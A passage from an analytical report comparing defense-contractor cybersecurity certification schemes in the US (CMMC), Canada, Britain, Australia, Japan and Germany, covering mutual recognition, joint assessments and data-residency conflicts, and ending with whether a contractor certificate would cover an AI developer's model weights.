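From spring 2027, American contractors may instead have difficulty qualifying for Canadian contracts, because Canada plans to require outside assessments for sensitive work just as they have less reason to get them. Canada's guidance does not specify whether a self-assessed CMMC status could replace a Canadian Level 2 certificate. Canada will probably insist on an outside assessment, because otherwise American bidders would avoid an expense that their Canadian competitors had to pay.

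### If the United States moved to Revision 3

To adopt Revision 3, the Pentagon would need to change both the class deviation that holds clause 7012 to Revision 2 and the CMMC regulation, which names Revision 2. It could withdraw the deviation quickly, but it can change the regulation only through formal rulemaking. It has started to prepare. In April 2025 it published its own values for the blanks in Revision 3, according to *NIST 800-171 Rev 3*, a guide for defense contractors. Crowell & Moring reported that the Pentagon had begun to raise the possibility that contractors could adopt the new edition voluntarily.

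A common edition would save suppliers a good deal of work because they could organize their evidence once, under one set of numbers, and show it to assessors in both countries. Suppliers with British contracts would also benefit, since the British ministry's comparison table uses Revision 3.

The two countries' requirements could differ again if each government fills in the blanks differently. If the Pentagon gave contractors 30 days to install security updates and Canada gave them 14, a contractor that took three weeks would pass in the United States and fail in Canada under identical wording. If the Pentagon filled the encryption blank with "FIPS-validated" and Canada filled it with a list of methods, the contractor would again face two different encryption requirements.

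The FFRDC/UARC Security Council (2024), a group representing research centers that work for the US government, warned NIST before Revision 3 was final that companies working for several agencies would have to meet the most restrictive values any of them set. The same would apply to companies working for several countries. Canada could prevent most of this by adopting the Pentagon's values wherever it has no reason to differ, and it could do so without American permission.

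Another American rule could affect how long the gap lasts. In January 2025 the US government proposed a standard CUI contract clause for all its agencies, which would give suppliers to civilian agencies the same basic duties as defense contractors. The buyer would list the CUI in each contract on a standard form, much as Canada requires its buyers to identify specified information. That could also help with the poor marking that contractors blame for much of CMMC's cost.

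The proposed civilian rule specifies Revision 2. If the government adopted it unchanged, moving to Revision 3 later would mean amending both the civilian rule and the Pentagon's, and Canadian suppliers would face the older edition in more contracts. If the final rule specified Revision 3 instead, the Pentagon would be using a different edition from the rest of its government and would have a strong reason to adopt Revision 3 too. In either case, the clause would set requirements for protecting data but would not oblige the Pentagon to accept a certificate from a Canadian assessor.

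## Three other designs in Australia, Japan and Germany

Canada asked the Pentagon to accept its certificates, without success. Australia had already tried a more modest approach in 2021, when it let suppliers meet its cyber security rules by following an American, British or international standard instead of its own. It has since withdrawn that choice. Japan wrote a national standard at the same level as the American one. Germany can classify information that the Pentagon would treat as CUI, so its rules for protecting that information come from its system for classified documents.

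### Joining the Australian program

Members of Australia's Defence Industry Security Program (DISP) must follow rules on governance, staff, premises and cyber security, which the Australian Department of Defence sets out in *Defence Industry Security Program* (2026). Any Australian business can apply, even without a defense contract, whereas an American company needs a sponsor for a facility clearance. A company must join if it works with information classified PROTECTED or higher, handles weapons or explosives, guards defense sites, trades under the Australia-US defense trade treaty, or has a contract that requires membership.

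Each of the four areas has the same levels, which follow the Australian classification grades:

| Level | Most sensitive information | Cyber security requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | OFFICIAL: Sensitive | The Essential Eight at Maturity Level 2 |
| 1 | PROTECTED | The same, plus a system that Defence has accredited for PROTECTED |
| 2 | SECRET | The same, plus a network accredited for SECRET |
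| 3 | TOP SECRET | The same, plus a network accredited for TOP SECRET |

A company can hold different levels in different areas. A consultancy that needs SECRET clearances for its employees but keeps no secret files could hold Level 2 for staff and the entry level for cyber security. It would also need Level 2 for governance, because a company's governance level must match its highest level in any other area.

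Suppose an Australian machine shop, also with thirty employees, receives the bracket drawing marked OFFICIAL: Sensitive, the closest Australian counterpart to CUI. The shop has to join only if its contract requires it. If it joined, it would appoint a senior manager as chief security officer and an employee as security officer, though the owner could do both jobs. It would also write policies on risk, incidents, staff screening, insider threats and overseas travel, and disclose its foreign owners, directors and investors. Defence charges no fee.

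The American shop could not join, because the Australian Department of Defence admits only businesses registered in Australia. The department tells applicants that foreign companies can still work on classified Australian contracts if their country has a security agreement with Australia and the two governments confirm the company's facility clearance. Australia therefore relies on another government's decision that a company may hold secrets, but its program rules have no similar provision for a CMMC certificate.

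Membership has no expiry date. Under the Australian Department of Defence's *Requirements of a DISP Member* (2026), members must report security incidents within 24 hours, while the American clause allows 72. A board of Australian citizens must agree to the company's yearly security report, and the company's mail server for the program must be in Australia. Members may not store or process Defence data in jurisdictions where foreign governments have mechanisms to access it. Read literally, that rules out most countries, since most governments can obtain a court order for data on their territory. A supplier that moved its drawings to an American government cloud to satisfy the Pentagon should ask before putting Australian drawings there.

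### The Essential Eight

The cyber requirement is the Essential Eight, a list of measures from the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency. Companies must:

- run only programs on an approved list
- install security updates for applications promptly
- do the same for operating systems
- restrict Microsoft Office macros, small programs inside documents that attackers often misuse
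- tighten the settings of browsers and similar software
- limit administrator accounts
- require a second proof of identity at log-in
- keep regular backups and test them

Maturity levels run from zero to three, and DISP members need Level 2. A questionnaire breaks the eight measures into 107 controls, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Important Cyber Update*. Some are very specific, such as the requirement to update internet-facing applications within 48 hours.

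If the Australian shop had the same four gaps as the American one, it would fail on its irregular updates and password-only log-ins. The eight measures don't cover the other two gaps, unencrypted drawings and workstations that don't lock themselves, although Defence has other rules on how members transfer its information.

The scope also differs from CMMC's. The Essential Eight apply to the corporate systems that a member uses to correspond with Defence. These include the office computers that handle the shop's email, which CMMC lets the shop leave out of its assessment. The Australian wording might not cover a drawing server that has no connection to those computers, so the two governments could assess different machines at the same company.

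### Why foreign standards lost their place

Applicants could choose among four standards, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Cyber Accreditations Standards Fact sheet* (2021). One was the "Top 4", which required companies to allow only approved programs, update applications and operating systems, and limit administrator accounts. The others were NIST SP 800-171, the British Def Stan 05-138, and the international standard ISO 27001 with its companion, ISO 27002. Only companies that already had to meet the British standard under an older arrangement could choose it.

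Australia accepted foreign standards but not foreign certificates. A company that followed the American standard, NIST SP 800-171, still had to apply to Defence, which decided whether to admit it. The foreign standards were also harder to meet. A supplier that chose NIST SP 800-171 had to meet 110 requirements, while a competitor that chose the Top 4 had to implement four measures. The American standard also requires a second proof of identity, which the Top 4 did not include.

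In September 2024 Defence raised the minimum from the Top 4 to all eight measures, and assessments against the Top 4 ended on November 15, 2025. Under the current rules, a company can use its records from any of the three foreign standards to show "in part" how it meets the Essential Eight. But Defence does not treat those standards as equivalent, and the company must still complete the questionnaire for each of the eight measures.

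The Australian Department of Defence's *Changes to DSPF Principle 16 and Control 16.1* (2024) states that Defence raised the minimum to keep members' controls effective against attacks, but gives no reason for demoting the foreign standards. A comparison of the texts suggests a possible reason, which is that a supplier could meet all 110 requirements in Revision 2 of the American standard and still miss Maturity Level 2 on four of the Essential Eight measures. The American standard lets a company block known bad programs instead of allowing only approved ones, as the Essential Eight require. The American standard also requires a company to protect the confidentiality of its backups but not to make any. It leaves the deadline for updates largely to the company, which affects two measures because the Essential Eight count updates to applications and operating systems separately.

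These are good reasons not to treat the standards as equal, but weaker reasons for dropping the choice altogether, because Defence could have accepted the American standard plus a short list of additions. The American standard's 110 requirements also cover things the Essential Eight leave out, such as encrypting files in transit. Defence gave up some breadth and gained one set of questions whose answers it can compare across all its members.

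The change also affects Australia's arrangement with Britain. In 2021 the Australian Department of Defence told members that they could handle British OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE information, and it listed the four standards on the old menu as the entry-level standards. A supplier relying on that arrangement should check whether Britain has accepted the new minimum.

### How Defence checks its members

In Australia, Defence staff, rather than private assessors like the C3PAOs, review an applicant's documents and questionnaire and interview its security staff by phone. The applicant must fix any gaps before it joins, and then attests to its own compliance every year. Defence selects some members, according to risk, for a desktop audit with another phone interview, and others for a "deep dive audit" with site visits. If an existing member falls short of Maturity Level 2, Defence may put it on an improvement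 plan, and it can suspend or expel members that don't carry out its recommendations.

If Defence never selects a company for a deep dive, it relies on documents, answers and a phone call, and no government official has watched the company's staff use its systems. Entry-level membership is therefore closer to a reviewed self-assessment than to a CMMC certificate, although the reviewer works for the buyer and not for a firm that the supplier pays.

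A 2021 review by Australia's national audit office found that Defence could not be confident that the program worked and could not identify which of its active contracts required membership, according to InnovationAus' *Significant flaws found in Defence’s contractor security vetting*. Defence has since rewritten the rules and moved applications online, so these findings may be out of date.

The government's own record is another reason to doubt self-attested compliance. Maturity Level 2 has been mandatory for much of the government since July 2022, but only 22 percent of government entities reached it on all eight measures in 2024–25, according to IDM's *Legacy IT Still Blocking Government Cyber Uplift*. The share had dropped from 25 to 15 percent after ASD tightened the requirements in November 2023. A machine shop may find the level easier to reach because its network is simpler than a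 government department's, but it has far fewer people to do the work and must keep up when ASD changes the requirements.

On October 15, 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) announced ASD Essentials, which will replace the Essential Eight and drop its single maturity rating. Organizations will instead report on each area of their systems, such as identity services, and back their ratings with evidence such as independent tests, according to iTnews' *ASD’s Essential Eight replacement moves away from maturity ladder*. The government has not decided when the new framework becomes mandatory and expects the transition to take the next year or two. Under the existing DISP rules, the requirement will shift to whatever replaces the Essential Eight. Members will then have to show a result that is not a single number, which will make it harder for a foreign ministry to match against its own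 levels.

### Japan

Japan's planning began with the American standard. In a 2018 presentation, Toshihiko Fujii, a senior official at the defense ministry's procurement agency, described an effort to raise the security requirements for Japanese contractors to about the level of the new American ones (藤井, 2018, *防衛装備庁が来年度から始める新たな調達基準の考え方*). According to the presentation's title, the new standard would start the following fiscal year. The ministry instead completed it in March 2022 and applied it from fiscal 2023, according to *防衛省のサイバーセキュリティ調達基準の元となったNIST SP 800-171とは* (2022), an article by the security software company Trend Micro.

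Japan's standard adopts controls at the same level as NIST SP 800-171, according to *防衛産業サイバーセキュリティ基準について* (2024), a one-page summary from the Ministry of Defense. The previous standard concentrated on keeping attackers out. The new one gives more weight to responding after a breach, so contractors must monitor logs and network traffic, limit the damage and rebuild systems from backups. It also covers physical security and the way a company organizes its security work. Its text differs from NIST's, as the backup requirement shows, and the ministry finished it two years before NIST published Revision 3.

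The standard reaches suppliers through a special clause in their contracts, Japan's Ministry of Defense's *装備品等及び役務の調達における情報セキュリティの確保に関する特約条項* (2025). It protects information that the ministry has designated, much as Canadian buyers must identify "specified information" in the contract. Suppose a Japanese machine shop receives the bracket drawing with such a designation. It must write three documents:

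1. a basic policy on information security
2. a set of rules that carries out the policy
3. procedures for applying the rules to its systems

The ministry must confirm these documents. If it has already confirmed identical ones under another contract, the shop only has to notify the ministry. The shop needs the ministry's confirmation before changing them. The clause also makes the contractor responsible for directing and supervising its subcontractors, and the standard applies to every subcontractor that handles the protected information.

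A shop with several contracts is better off under this rule than under the British one, which still requires even certified companies to complete a full questionnaire for each contract. The ministry is also the buyer, so it has no reason to please the shop. But confirming a document shows only that the shop has promised the right things. A written procedure can require phone codes at log-in while the machinists still use passwords alone, and only a visit or a test would reveal that. The shop also gets confirmed paperwork rather than a score or a graded certificate, so it has little to show a foreign customer.

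The ministry's summary mentions neither a transition period nor outside auditors. A supplier therefore has to find its deadline in its contract or ask the procurement agency.

### Germany's lowest grade

If the German armed forces consider the bracket drawing sensitive, they can classify it as VS-NfD ("for official use only"). This is the lowest of four classification grades and applies to information whose disclosure could be disadvantageous to Germany or one of its states.

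From the next grade up, a company needs a clearance from the economy ministry, and its employees need personal clearances. At VS-NfD, the customer instead adds an instruction sheet, the VS-NfD-Merkblatt, to the contract. The sheet, part of the economy ministry's handbook on protecting secrets in industry, requires the company to show the drawing only to employees who need it for the job and to brief them on their duties. Employees must lock the drawing away when they are not using it and destroy copies so that nobody can reconstruct them. The company must pass the same duties on to its subcontractors.

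To send the drawing over the internet, the company must encrypt it with a product that the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) has approved for this grade. The BSI evaluates individual products and sets conditions for their use. American validation under FIPS is a separate process, so a file-transfer service that meets the Pentagon's requirements does not automatically qualify in Germany. A shop that works for both customers may need two tools to send similar drawings to the same plating firm.

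The company agrees to follow the sheet. Companies generally also document and approve their own computer systems for the grade, which German industry calls self-accreditation. The economy ministry revises its handbook, so a supplier should ask its customer for the current versions of the sheet and this declaration.

This leaves the German customer with much the same problem as a Pentagon buyer reading a self-assessed score, except that the German customer doesn't get a score. Product approval does involve independent experts, who examine the encryption but don't check whether the technician installed it properly or whether the machinists bypass it by sending drawings from a private email account.

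### One drawing under two laws

Suppose American and German engineers together design the bracket for an aircraft that both air forces will fly. The Pentagon marks its copy of the design CUI, an unclassified category, while the German ministry classifies its copy as VS-NfD. The two copies list the same dimensions, alloy and tolerances, and the machine shop has both on its server.

The United States abolished its own "Restricted" grade in 1953, so it has no grade that matches the German copy's. It has a special treatment, "Confidential – Modified Handling", for foreign documents whose owners protect them less strictly than American Confidential material. Whether it applies to the shop depends on the security agreement between the two governments and on the contract. If it does, the shop may have to handle a drawing under the American system for classified documents, even though its German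 counterpart keeps the same drawing in an ordinary locked cabinet.

This also changes who may inspect the shop. For the American copy, the Pentagon can send DIBCAC, and the shop can hire a private C3PAO. Neither can decide for the German government whether the shop protects a German classified document. German officials can't inspect an American factory on their own, so a check on the German copy would normally go through the American agency that handles classified contracts. A private assessor working on the server should also avoid opening the German drawing, because the work doesn't require seeing it, and the assessor can test the log-in settings without reading any of the files.

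The reverse case is also difficult. A German shop that receives only the American copy holds no German classified document, so the instruction sheet does not apply, and the shop's duties come from the American contract clause. A Pentagon team would ordinarily need the German government's consent to inspect the shop, because they would be foreign officials visiting a private company in Germany.

A certificate for one copy can still be useful evidence about the other, because the same locks and log-ins protect both. But a treaty recognizing certificates for unclassified data would not by itself cover the German copy, and an agreement on classified documents would not cover the American one.

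### How the three compare

| | Australia | Japan | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Essential Eight at Maturity Level 2, with a replacement on the way | National standard at the level of NIST SP 800-171 | Instruction sheet in the contract, with BSI-approved encryption |
| Who checks | Defence reviews answers and documents, and visits selected members | The ministry confirms the company's security documents | Mainly the company itself, while the BSI evaluates products |
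| Foreign evidence | Counts in part, but the company must answer for all eight measures | Similar controls make records reusable, but the ministry must still confirm the documents | American validation does not replace BSI approval |

Unlike CMMC as it was designed, and the schemes Britain and Canada have chosen, none of the three relies on accredited private firms to certify suppliers, so recognition would have to take a different form. If Canada accepted Australian membership, it would be relying on the judgment of Australian officials, whom it already trusts with secrets, whereas accepting a German supplier's declaration would mean relying on the supplier itself.

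## A foreign supplier facing several schemes at once

A company that sells defense parts in several countries has to prove its security to each country separately, even if it uses the same staff and computers for every customer. For example, a British company with sixty employees might machine aircraft hinges and brackets for an American prime contractor, the British Ministry of Defence and a Canadian prime contractor. One network might carry all their drawings, along with the company's email, payroll and machine controllers.

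The American drawings are CUI. The ministry has rated its contract Level 2, the grade for high risk. The Canadian drawings contain specified information for a military aircraft, which would probably require Canadian Level 2.

### Three customers and their assessments

The middle column of the table shows what would apply if the Pentagon had introduced CMMC as designed and Canada had introduced its Level 2 as planned. The last column gives the rules in force in December 2026.

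| Customer | Full design | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| American prime | Outside assessment against 110 requirements every three years, with a yearly affirmation | Self-assessment against the same 110 every three years, with a yearly affirmation |
| British ministry | Yearly questionnaire on 139 requirements and a yearly Cyber Essentials Plus test, with a full outside certificate every three years if the buyer demands one | The same |
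| Canadian prime | Outside assessment against 98 requirements every three years, with a yearly statement | Yearly self-assessment against 13 requirements, if the contract asks for it |

If all the schemes were fully in force, the company could face three complete assessments by outside firms every three years, one for each country, as well as the yearly British Cyber Essentials Plus test. If the American part belonged to a critical program, the Pentagon's own assessors would also examine the company for CMMC Level 3. In December 2026, the only outside check the rules require is the Cyber Essentials Plus test.

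Despite the suspension, the American prime contractor may make an outside certificate a condition of the order. The prime sets the CMMC level for its subcontractors. The Department of Defense's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2025), the rule that put CMMC into contracts, bars it from passing CUI to a supplier that has not indicated that it meets that level. The supplier can send a screenshot of its status or a copy of its certificate as proof.

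Under the same rule, the company could avoid a CMMC assessment in two ways. CMMC does not apply to contracts exclusively for commercial off-the-shelf items, such as standard catalogue bolts, but brackets made to a military drawing don't qualify. The company also needs no assessment if it never handles CUI or FCI on its own systems, for example because its engineers view the drawings only on the prime's system. That could work for preparing a quote, but it is harder for machining, because someone has to get the dimensions into the milling machine.

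Canada is willing to consider a CMMC status in place of its own certificate. If it extended that offer to a British company with an American certificate, the company could satisfy two of its three customers with one outside assessment. The certificate is voluntary for now, but the company may want one before Canada introduces Level 2 in spring 2027.

### What it can reuse and what it must repeat

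If every employee logs in with a phone code, one printout of the log-in settings helps to satisfy all three customers, since they all require a second proof of identity. Each outside assessor would still want to interview the technician and watch someone log in.

Encryption takes more care because only the Pentagon requires a FIPS-validated product. The company saves work by buying one at the start, since that product would probably satisfy the other two customers too.

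Some evidence satisfies only one scheme. None of the 110 American requirements calls for the yearly recovery test, break-in attempt and data-theft test that the British ministry asks for at Level 2. The Pentagon asks for a security plan built around its own requirements. A mapping between the standards helps the technician find the right file, but he still has to write separate answers for each scheme.

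If the supplier kept a single network, all three assessments would cover roughly the same computers, including the payroll computer. Moving the American drawings to a separate network would shorten the American assessment, but the British certificate would still cover the whole company, and the technician would have two networks to document.

Costs are known only for the American scheme. In its proposal to the Pentagon's review, PreVeil put the assessment at $30,000 to $50,000 and said the documentation had historically cost $40,000 to $70,000 in consultants' time. The total of $70,000 to $120,000 is consistent with the Pentagon's estimate of about $102,000. PreVeil sells software that it says does the documentation for much less, so it has a reason to make consultants look expensive.

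When a company has several customers, much of its documentation carries over from one scheme to the next, but the assessors' fees do not. If British and Canadian assessors charged what PreVeil gives for American ones, a company certified in all three countries would pay $90,000 to $150,000 in fees every three years. Full recognition would save it two of the three fees, or $60,000 to $100,000. The assumption of equal fees is a guess, since neither Britain nor Canada publishes a standard price. Neither sum includes bringing the network up to standard, which can easily take a six-figure investment, according to Mondaq's *The CMMC Pause, Supply Chain Chokepoints*. The company makes most of that investment once for all three customers, so recognition would do little to reduce it.

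Under the December 2026 rules, the company pays no American or Canadian assessor. The suspension has cut its fees more than any recognition agreement under discussion would have, although its customers also know less about its network.

### The American position

The Pentagon accepts no foreign certificate in place of its own. In May 2025 James Gillooley, an official in its CMMC office, told a conference "No reciprocity. Period.", according to Summit 7's *Does My International Company Have to Do CMMC?*. The Pentagon's published FAQ has the same effect. Allies need not set up CMMC programs of their own, and a foreign company that needs a certificate can choose any approved assessment firm, American or foreign.

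Before the Department of Defense put CMMC into contracts, one commenter urged it to work with allies toward mutual recognition. Another asked whether and when it might treat international standards as equivalent to CMMC, and a third asked whether a Taiwanese accreditation body could issue the certificate. The Department answered them together, saying that a contractor bound by NIST SP 800-171, "whether foreign or domestic", has to secure its systems, and that CMMC only checks whether it has done so. It did not directly answer the question about equivalence or give a timeline.

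The Pentagon opened its own program to foreign firms instead of recognizing other countries' programs. A foreign firm can become an accredited assessor, train its staff as an American firm does, and certify companies in any country. Matt Travis, the head of The Cyber AB, said, for example, that an Italian assessment firm could certify both Italian and American suppliers, and called the result "a free trade zone in CMMC". He thought separate agreements with many countries would have caused problems because their programs were not all at the same level.

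The British parts maker might therefore hire an assessor from Birmingham and avoid paying for flights from Virginia. The Birmingham firm would have to work in English and pass the same screening for foreign ownership, control or influence as an American firm. But it would still test the same 110 requirements and use the company's British certificate only as a source of evidence.

This openness matters less if few firms use it. One commenter on the contract rule doubted that assessors could work outside the United States. Experts quoted in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) said the program needed thousands more assessors even within the United States. With outside certification suspended, a British firm now has little reason to seek accreditation.

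The National Law Review's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II Implementation* (2026) lists the seven questions the Pentagon put to contractors in its review of CMMC, none of which concerned allied certificates. The task force reportedly concluded that CUI should be marked more clearly, which would help British suppliers in the same way as American ones.

### What "joint" means in a joint assessment

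In December 2025 the Defense Contract Management Agency (DCMA), the Pentagon agency that includes DIBCAC, issued guidance for assessments in which allied officials take part. DCMA's *International Joint Assessment Business Rules* (2025) defines a joint assessment as one that DIBCAC's assessors and a foreign government's assessors carry out together. Both judge the company against American requirements, so a British assessor, for example, would not be checking it against the British standard.

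The guidance covers foreign companies that seek CMMC Level 3, undergo the Pentagon's most thorough check against NIST SP 800-171 (which gives a "High" confidence level), or want to become CMMC assessors and must first pass an assessment of their own network.

If the British parts maker needed Level 3, the process would run roughly as follows:

1. DIBCAC's scheduler would tell the Pentagon's CMMC office about the request. Arranging an assessment abroad takes at least 90 days' notice.
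2. The British government would name its assessors. They would have to be government employees, or cleared contractors working directly for the government, with the same training as DIBCAC's own assessors. British officials would sign the training forms and confirm each year that the assessors are qualified.
3. DIBCAC's lead assessor would agree on the details of the plan with the British side. DIBCAC would decide how many of its own people to send, taking into account its earlier work with that country, American travel warnings and the partners' knowledge of cyber security.
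4. During the visit, the British assessors would hand in their notes in English.
5. The DIBCAC lead would decide whether the company met each requirement, and the result would then go through DIBCAC's usual approval process.

The British government would receive a copy of the report, but only the DIBCAC lead could enter the result in the Pentagon's databases. A team from both governments would handle any appeal by the company. The guidance reserves the decisions at every other stage for the Americans.

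Allied officials can therefore contribute work and knowledge, but they do not share the authority to certify. British assessors still learn how DIBCAC applies the standard, and the ministry gets a detailed report on one of its own suppliers. The guidance also makes the CMMC office responsible for discussing with other countries how they might fit into the program, which allows for closer cooperation later. But it does not require Britain to accept the report as proof under its own standard, or the Pentagon to accept a British report.

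The July 2026 suspension removed the main reason for these visits, because buyers may no longer require Level 3. Later CMMC milestones are "in abeyance until further notice", according to Mondaq's *DoD Suspends CMMC Deadlines And Seeks To Reassess Requirements* (2026). The Pentagon kept select government-led assessments, and the check that gives "High" confidence is government-led, so DIBCAC could presumably still bring British officials to such a check. The Department of War's *About CMMC*, which sets out the rules during the pause, does not mention joint assessments. Unless DIBCAC says otherwise, a foreign supplier can treat the guidance as usable for the occasional government visit but not for Level 3 during the pause.

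### Accepting the assessor's clearance

The Pentagon does rely on allied governments for one part of CMMC, the vetting of assessors. An assessor must pass a Tier 3 background investigation, which the US government also uses for Secret clearances. Foreigners are often not eligible, so the contract rule lets them meet a standard that the Pentagon determines is equivalent. That determination applies only to CMMC.

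Gillooley said that when an applicant's country has a security agreement with the United States, he contacts his counterpart there, who either confirms that the applicant holds a clearance or gets the applicant cleared. Either satisfies the Tier 3 requirement, Summit 7 reported.

A British assessor could therefore certify a machine shop in Ohio after passing a British background check, but the same program would not recognize the British ministry's finding that a company in Derby protects its drawings. This seems backwards at first, since an untrustworthy assessor could do more damage than one company with a weak network.

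Accepting an ally's clearance is different from accepting its certificate, though. A clearance shows that a person has been judged trustworthy, and the allies have made that judgment in similar ways for decades. The Cyber AB still trains and tests people who are cleared, and it can remove them from the program for poor work. Accepting the certificate would replace the whole American process rather than one step of it.

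### Cloud storage, personal data and other governments' files

The company can handle separate paperwork for each scheme, though it costs money. Conflicting duties are harder to deal with, and most of them concern where the data is and who can see it.

If the British company keeps American drawings with a cloud provider, clause 7012 requires the provider to match the FedRAMP Moderate baseline, a set of more than 300 American controls. A British provider may have excellent security and many British government customers without having gone through the FedRAMP process. Under a Pentagon memo of December 2023, a provider without FedRAMP authorization qualifies only if an assessor recognized by FedRAMP has found that it meets the whole baseline. A company with sixty employees can't make its provider pay for such an assessment. Ignoring the rule is risky, as the ILC Dover settlement shows.

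The simplest solution is to move everything to an American cloud that has the authorization, but that may cause trouble with the other customers. British and Canadian contracts can set their own conditions on storing information abroad, so the company would have to ask both customers before moving their drawings. An Australian customer would be even harder to accommodate, because Australia bans storage within reach of foreign governments.

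Choosing a data center in London doesn't fully solve this. Since 2018, US law has required American providers to hand over data they control in response to a valid legal order, even if they store it abroad. A provider that can show it stores the drawings only in Britain may still have to give them to an American court. Likewise, British police with a warrant can search a server in Derby that holds American drawings. Most of the time neither government has any interest in such drawings, but a contract that forbids foreign access doesn't usually make an exception for friendly governments.

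The incident rules create a conflict even if the company uses no cloud service. If it keeps all its work on a single network, the copies that clause 7012 requires it to keep after a break-in would include British and Canadian drawings. If the Pentagon asked for those copies, the company would not be entitled to hand over the drawings until the British ministry and the Canadian customer gave permission.

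Those copies would also contain employees' emails and payroll records. British data protection law restricts the transfer of personal data abroad without an approved safeguard or a specific exemption. It can also require the company to report a breach to the data protection regulator within 72 hours, the same time limit as the Pentagon's. The company's British contract would require it to report to the ministry too. When the Pentagon announced the suspension, iTnews reported industry lawyers' warnings that CMMC complicated business for international companies with competing privacy standards to follow. The difficulty remains because it comes mostly from clause 7012, which the Pentagon left in force.

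These conflicts are the best reason to give up the single network. If the American drawings were stored on a small separate network, on the company's own server, the company would need no FedRAMP provider for them, and the copies it kept after a break-in there would contain no payroll records or British drawings. But the company would have to produce a second set of evidence.

A foreign company also needs permission under American arms-export law to receive technical data about military items, and such data becomes CUI when it is part of a Pentagon contract, according to ExecutiveGov's *ITAR Sprint Advances General License, Faster Reviews*. In November 2026 the State Department was preparing a general license to speed up shipments to highly trusted allied governments. Easier export permission would not reduce the cyber security duties that come with technical data, and a CMMC certificate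 does not permit anyone to export that data.

### Testing the reasons for refusing recognition

As Canada's case showed, differences between the standards don't explain why the rule excluded every foreign program. The Pentagon could accept a British certificate for the requirements that match and have an American assessor check the rest.

Liability is a weaker explanation than it looks. The False Claims Act can apply to a British subcontractor that causes a false claim, but prosecutors would find it harder to collect evidence and money in Britain, and fewer employees there would know that they could sue. But the threat of liability comes mainly from the company's own affirmation, which the Pentagon could demand along with a foreign certificate.

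The present rules make liability even less convincing as a reason. In December 2026 the Pentagon lets the British company assess itself, so it relies entirely on the company's honesty and the threat of a lawsuit that would be difficult to bring. A British certificate from an outside assessor would at least show that someone else had examined the network. It couldn't replace the self-assessment, because it wouldn't cover all the same requirements, but it is odd to accept the company's word on 110 requirements while giving no weight to an independent finding on many of them.

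Scope is a more serious obstacle, since an old computer that holds finished American drawings could be in the American scope but outside the British one. The Pentagon could recognize only certificates that cover every system with American data. For the company with one network, the two scopes would be nearly the same.

Accreditation fits the facts best, as it did in Canada's case. The Pentagon accepts foreign assessors into CMMC if they come under The Cyber AB, and rejects findings from those who don't. Its Inspector General found weaknesses in how the program vets assessment firms and wanted a reauthorization process with continuing checks on them, according to Mondaq's *DoD audit flags weaknesses in cybersecurity certification vetting heightening compliance risks*. The Pentagon's difficulty supervising assessors at home gives it reason to worry about assessors it can't supervise, but leaves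 it in a poor position to claim that its supervision guarantees better results than Britain's.

National control overlaps with accreditation but goes further, since a government may want to make the final decision even when it trusts its ally's assessors. In joint assessments, the DIBCAC lead decides although the British assessors have had the same training. The Pentagon may also extend its control over unclassified work. Bradley Arant Boult Cummings' *Unclassified Defense Contractors* explains that a rule proposed in May 2026 would require reviews of foreign ownership and influence for contracts and subcontracts above $5 million, at any tier, with a general exception for commercial products and services. Foreign ownership would not automatically rule a company out, and the parties could agree on measures to reduce the risk. The rule is not final, and how it would treat a subcontractor that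 is itself foreign is an important question for the British company. The review would examine who can influence a company, which a cyber security certificate does not show.

The suspension gave other governments a reason to keep control of their own assessments. In July 2026 the Pentagon halted outside certification by memo, without publicly consulting its allies. A country that had abolished its own assessments and relied on American ones would have lost its outside check on the same day. Recognizing another country's certification ties a government to decisions that it doesn't make and that can change quickly.

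### How security products cross borders

States have solved part of this problem for security products such as firewalls and smart cards. Under an international standard called the Common Criteria, a manufacturer states what its product protects against, a laboratory tests those claims, and a national body issues a certificate. Canada, France, Germany, Britain and the United States agreed in 1998 to recognize one another's certificates, and more than 30 countries now belong to the arrangement, including all six whose supplier schemes appear here.

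Evaluations have seven assurance levels, which measure how deeply the laboratory examined the product, not how many security features it has. At level 2, the laboratory tests the product and studies an outline of its design. At level 4, it also examines part of the source code. At level 7, the manufacturer must prove properties of the design mathematically.

The members generally accept one another's certificates only up to level 2. Until 2014 the general limit was level 4. They now accept evaluations with elements of up to level 4 only if the laboratory used requirements that members had developed together for that type of product. Members may also refuse a certificate if the product will protect classified information or its equivalent. Some European states agreed on higher limits among themselves, especially for smart cards.

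The arrangement deals with the accreditation problem through mutual inspection. Experts from other members examine how a country's certification body works before its certificates count, and periodically afterward. The United States already accepts some security findings from laboratories it does not accredit, because it can check the people who supervise them. This is strong evidence that recognition is possible without direct control of the assessors.

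It is weaker evidence that the same method would work for suppliers. A firewall model is the same product in Ottawa and in Berlin, and a laboratory can test it again if someone doubts the result. A company's network exists in one place, changes every week and depends on whether sixty people follow the rules. Two competent assessors could visit the British parts maker a month apart and honestly disagree. The lower limit since 2014 also shows that, even with identical products and written test methods, members trusted one another's deeper evaluations only where they had worked out the details together.

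The joint assessments could help show whether supplier certificates are any more comparable. The British and American assessors could write down their findings on each requirement separately, before the DIBCAC lead decided, and then compare them. If they agreed on nearly everything in the first twenty companies, the case for recognizing British assessors would be much stronger. If they often disagreed, both governments would learn which requirements cause the disagreement. Under DCMA's guidance, the foreign assessors already hand in their notes, so the comparison would add little work to the visits.

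## What a contractor certificate would show about an AI developer's model weights

A defense customer may care about more than its own files on a supplier's computers. AI developers are the clearest example, because their model weights can be worth far more than any data the Pentagon sends them.

Suppose the Pentagon hires an AI developer with 1,500 employees to build a tool that predicts which aircraft parts will fail, and sends it maintenance records marked as CUI. The developer hires an accredited assessment firm, meets all 110 requirements of NIST SP 800-171 Revision 2 and receives a CMMC Level 2 certificate, which is voluntary in December 2026. The developer also owns the weights of its newest model, which it trained with its own money on non-government data. The certificate would not prove that those weights are safe from theft, though an official who sees it might think it does.

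### Whether the assessors look at the weights

A contractor certificate would probably not cover an AI developer's model weights. *Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information in Nonfederal Systems and Organizations*, by Ross, Pillitteri and colleagues, applies only to systems that handle or protect such information (CUI). The weights are the company's own information, so they are not CUI. They are not federal contract information (FCI) either, because the developer did not produce them under the contract.

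The developer also has a financial reason to keep the weights out of the assessment, because every computer in scope adds to the cost and a cluster with thousands of processors would add a great deal. Like the machine shop, the developer can confine its CUI to a separate network. If it keeps the maintenance records on forty laptops and a few servers behind their own firewall, the assessors examine those machines and the firewall and have no reason to visit the cluster that holds the weights.

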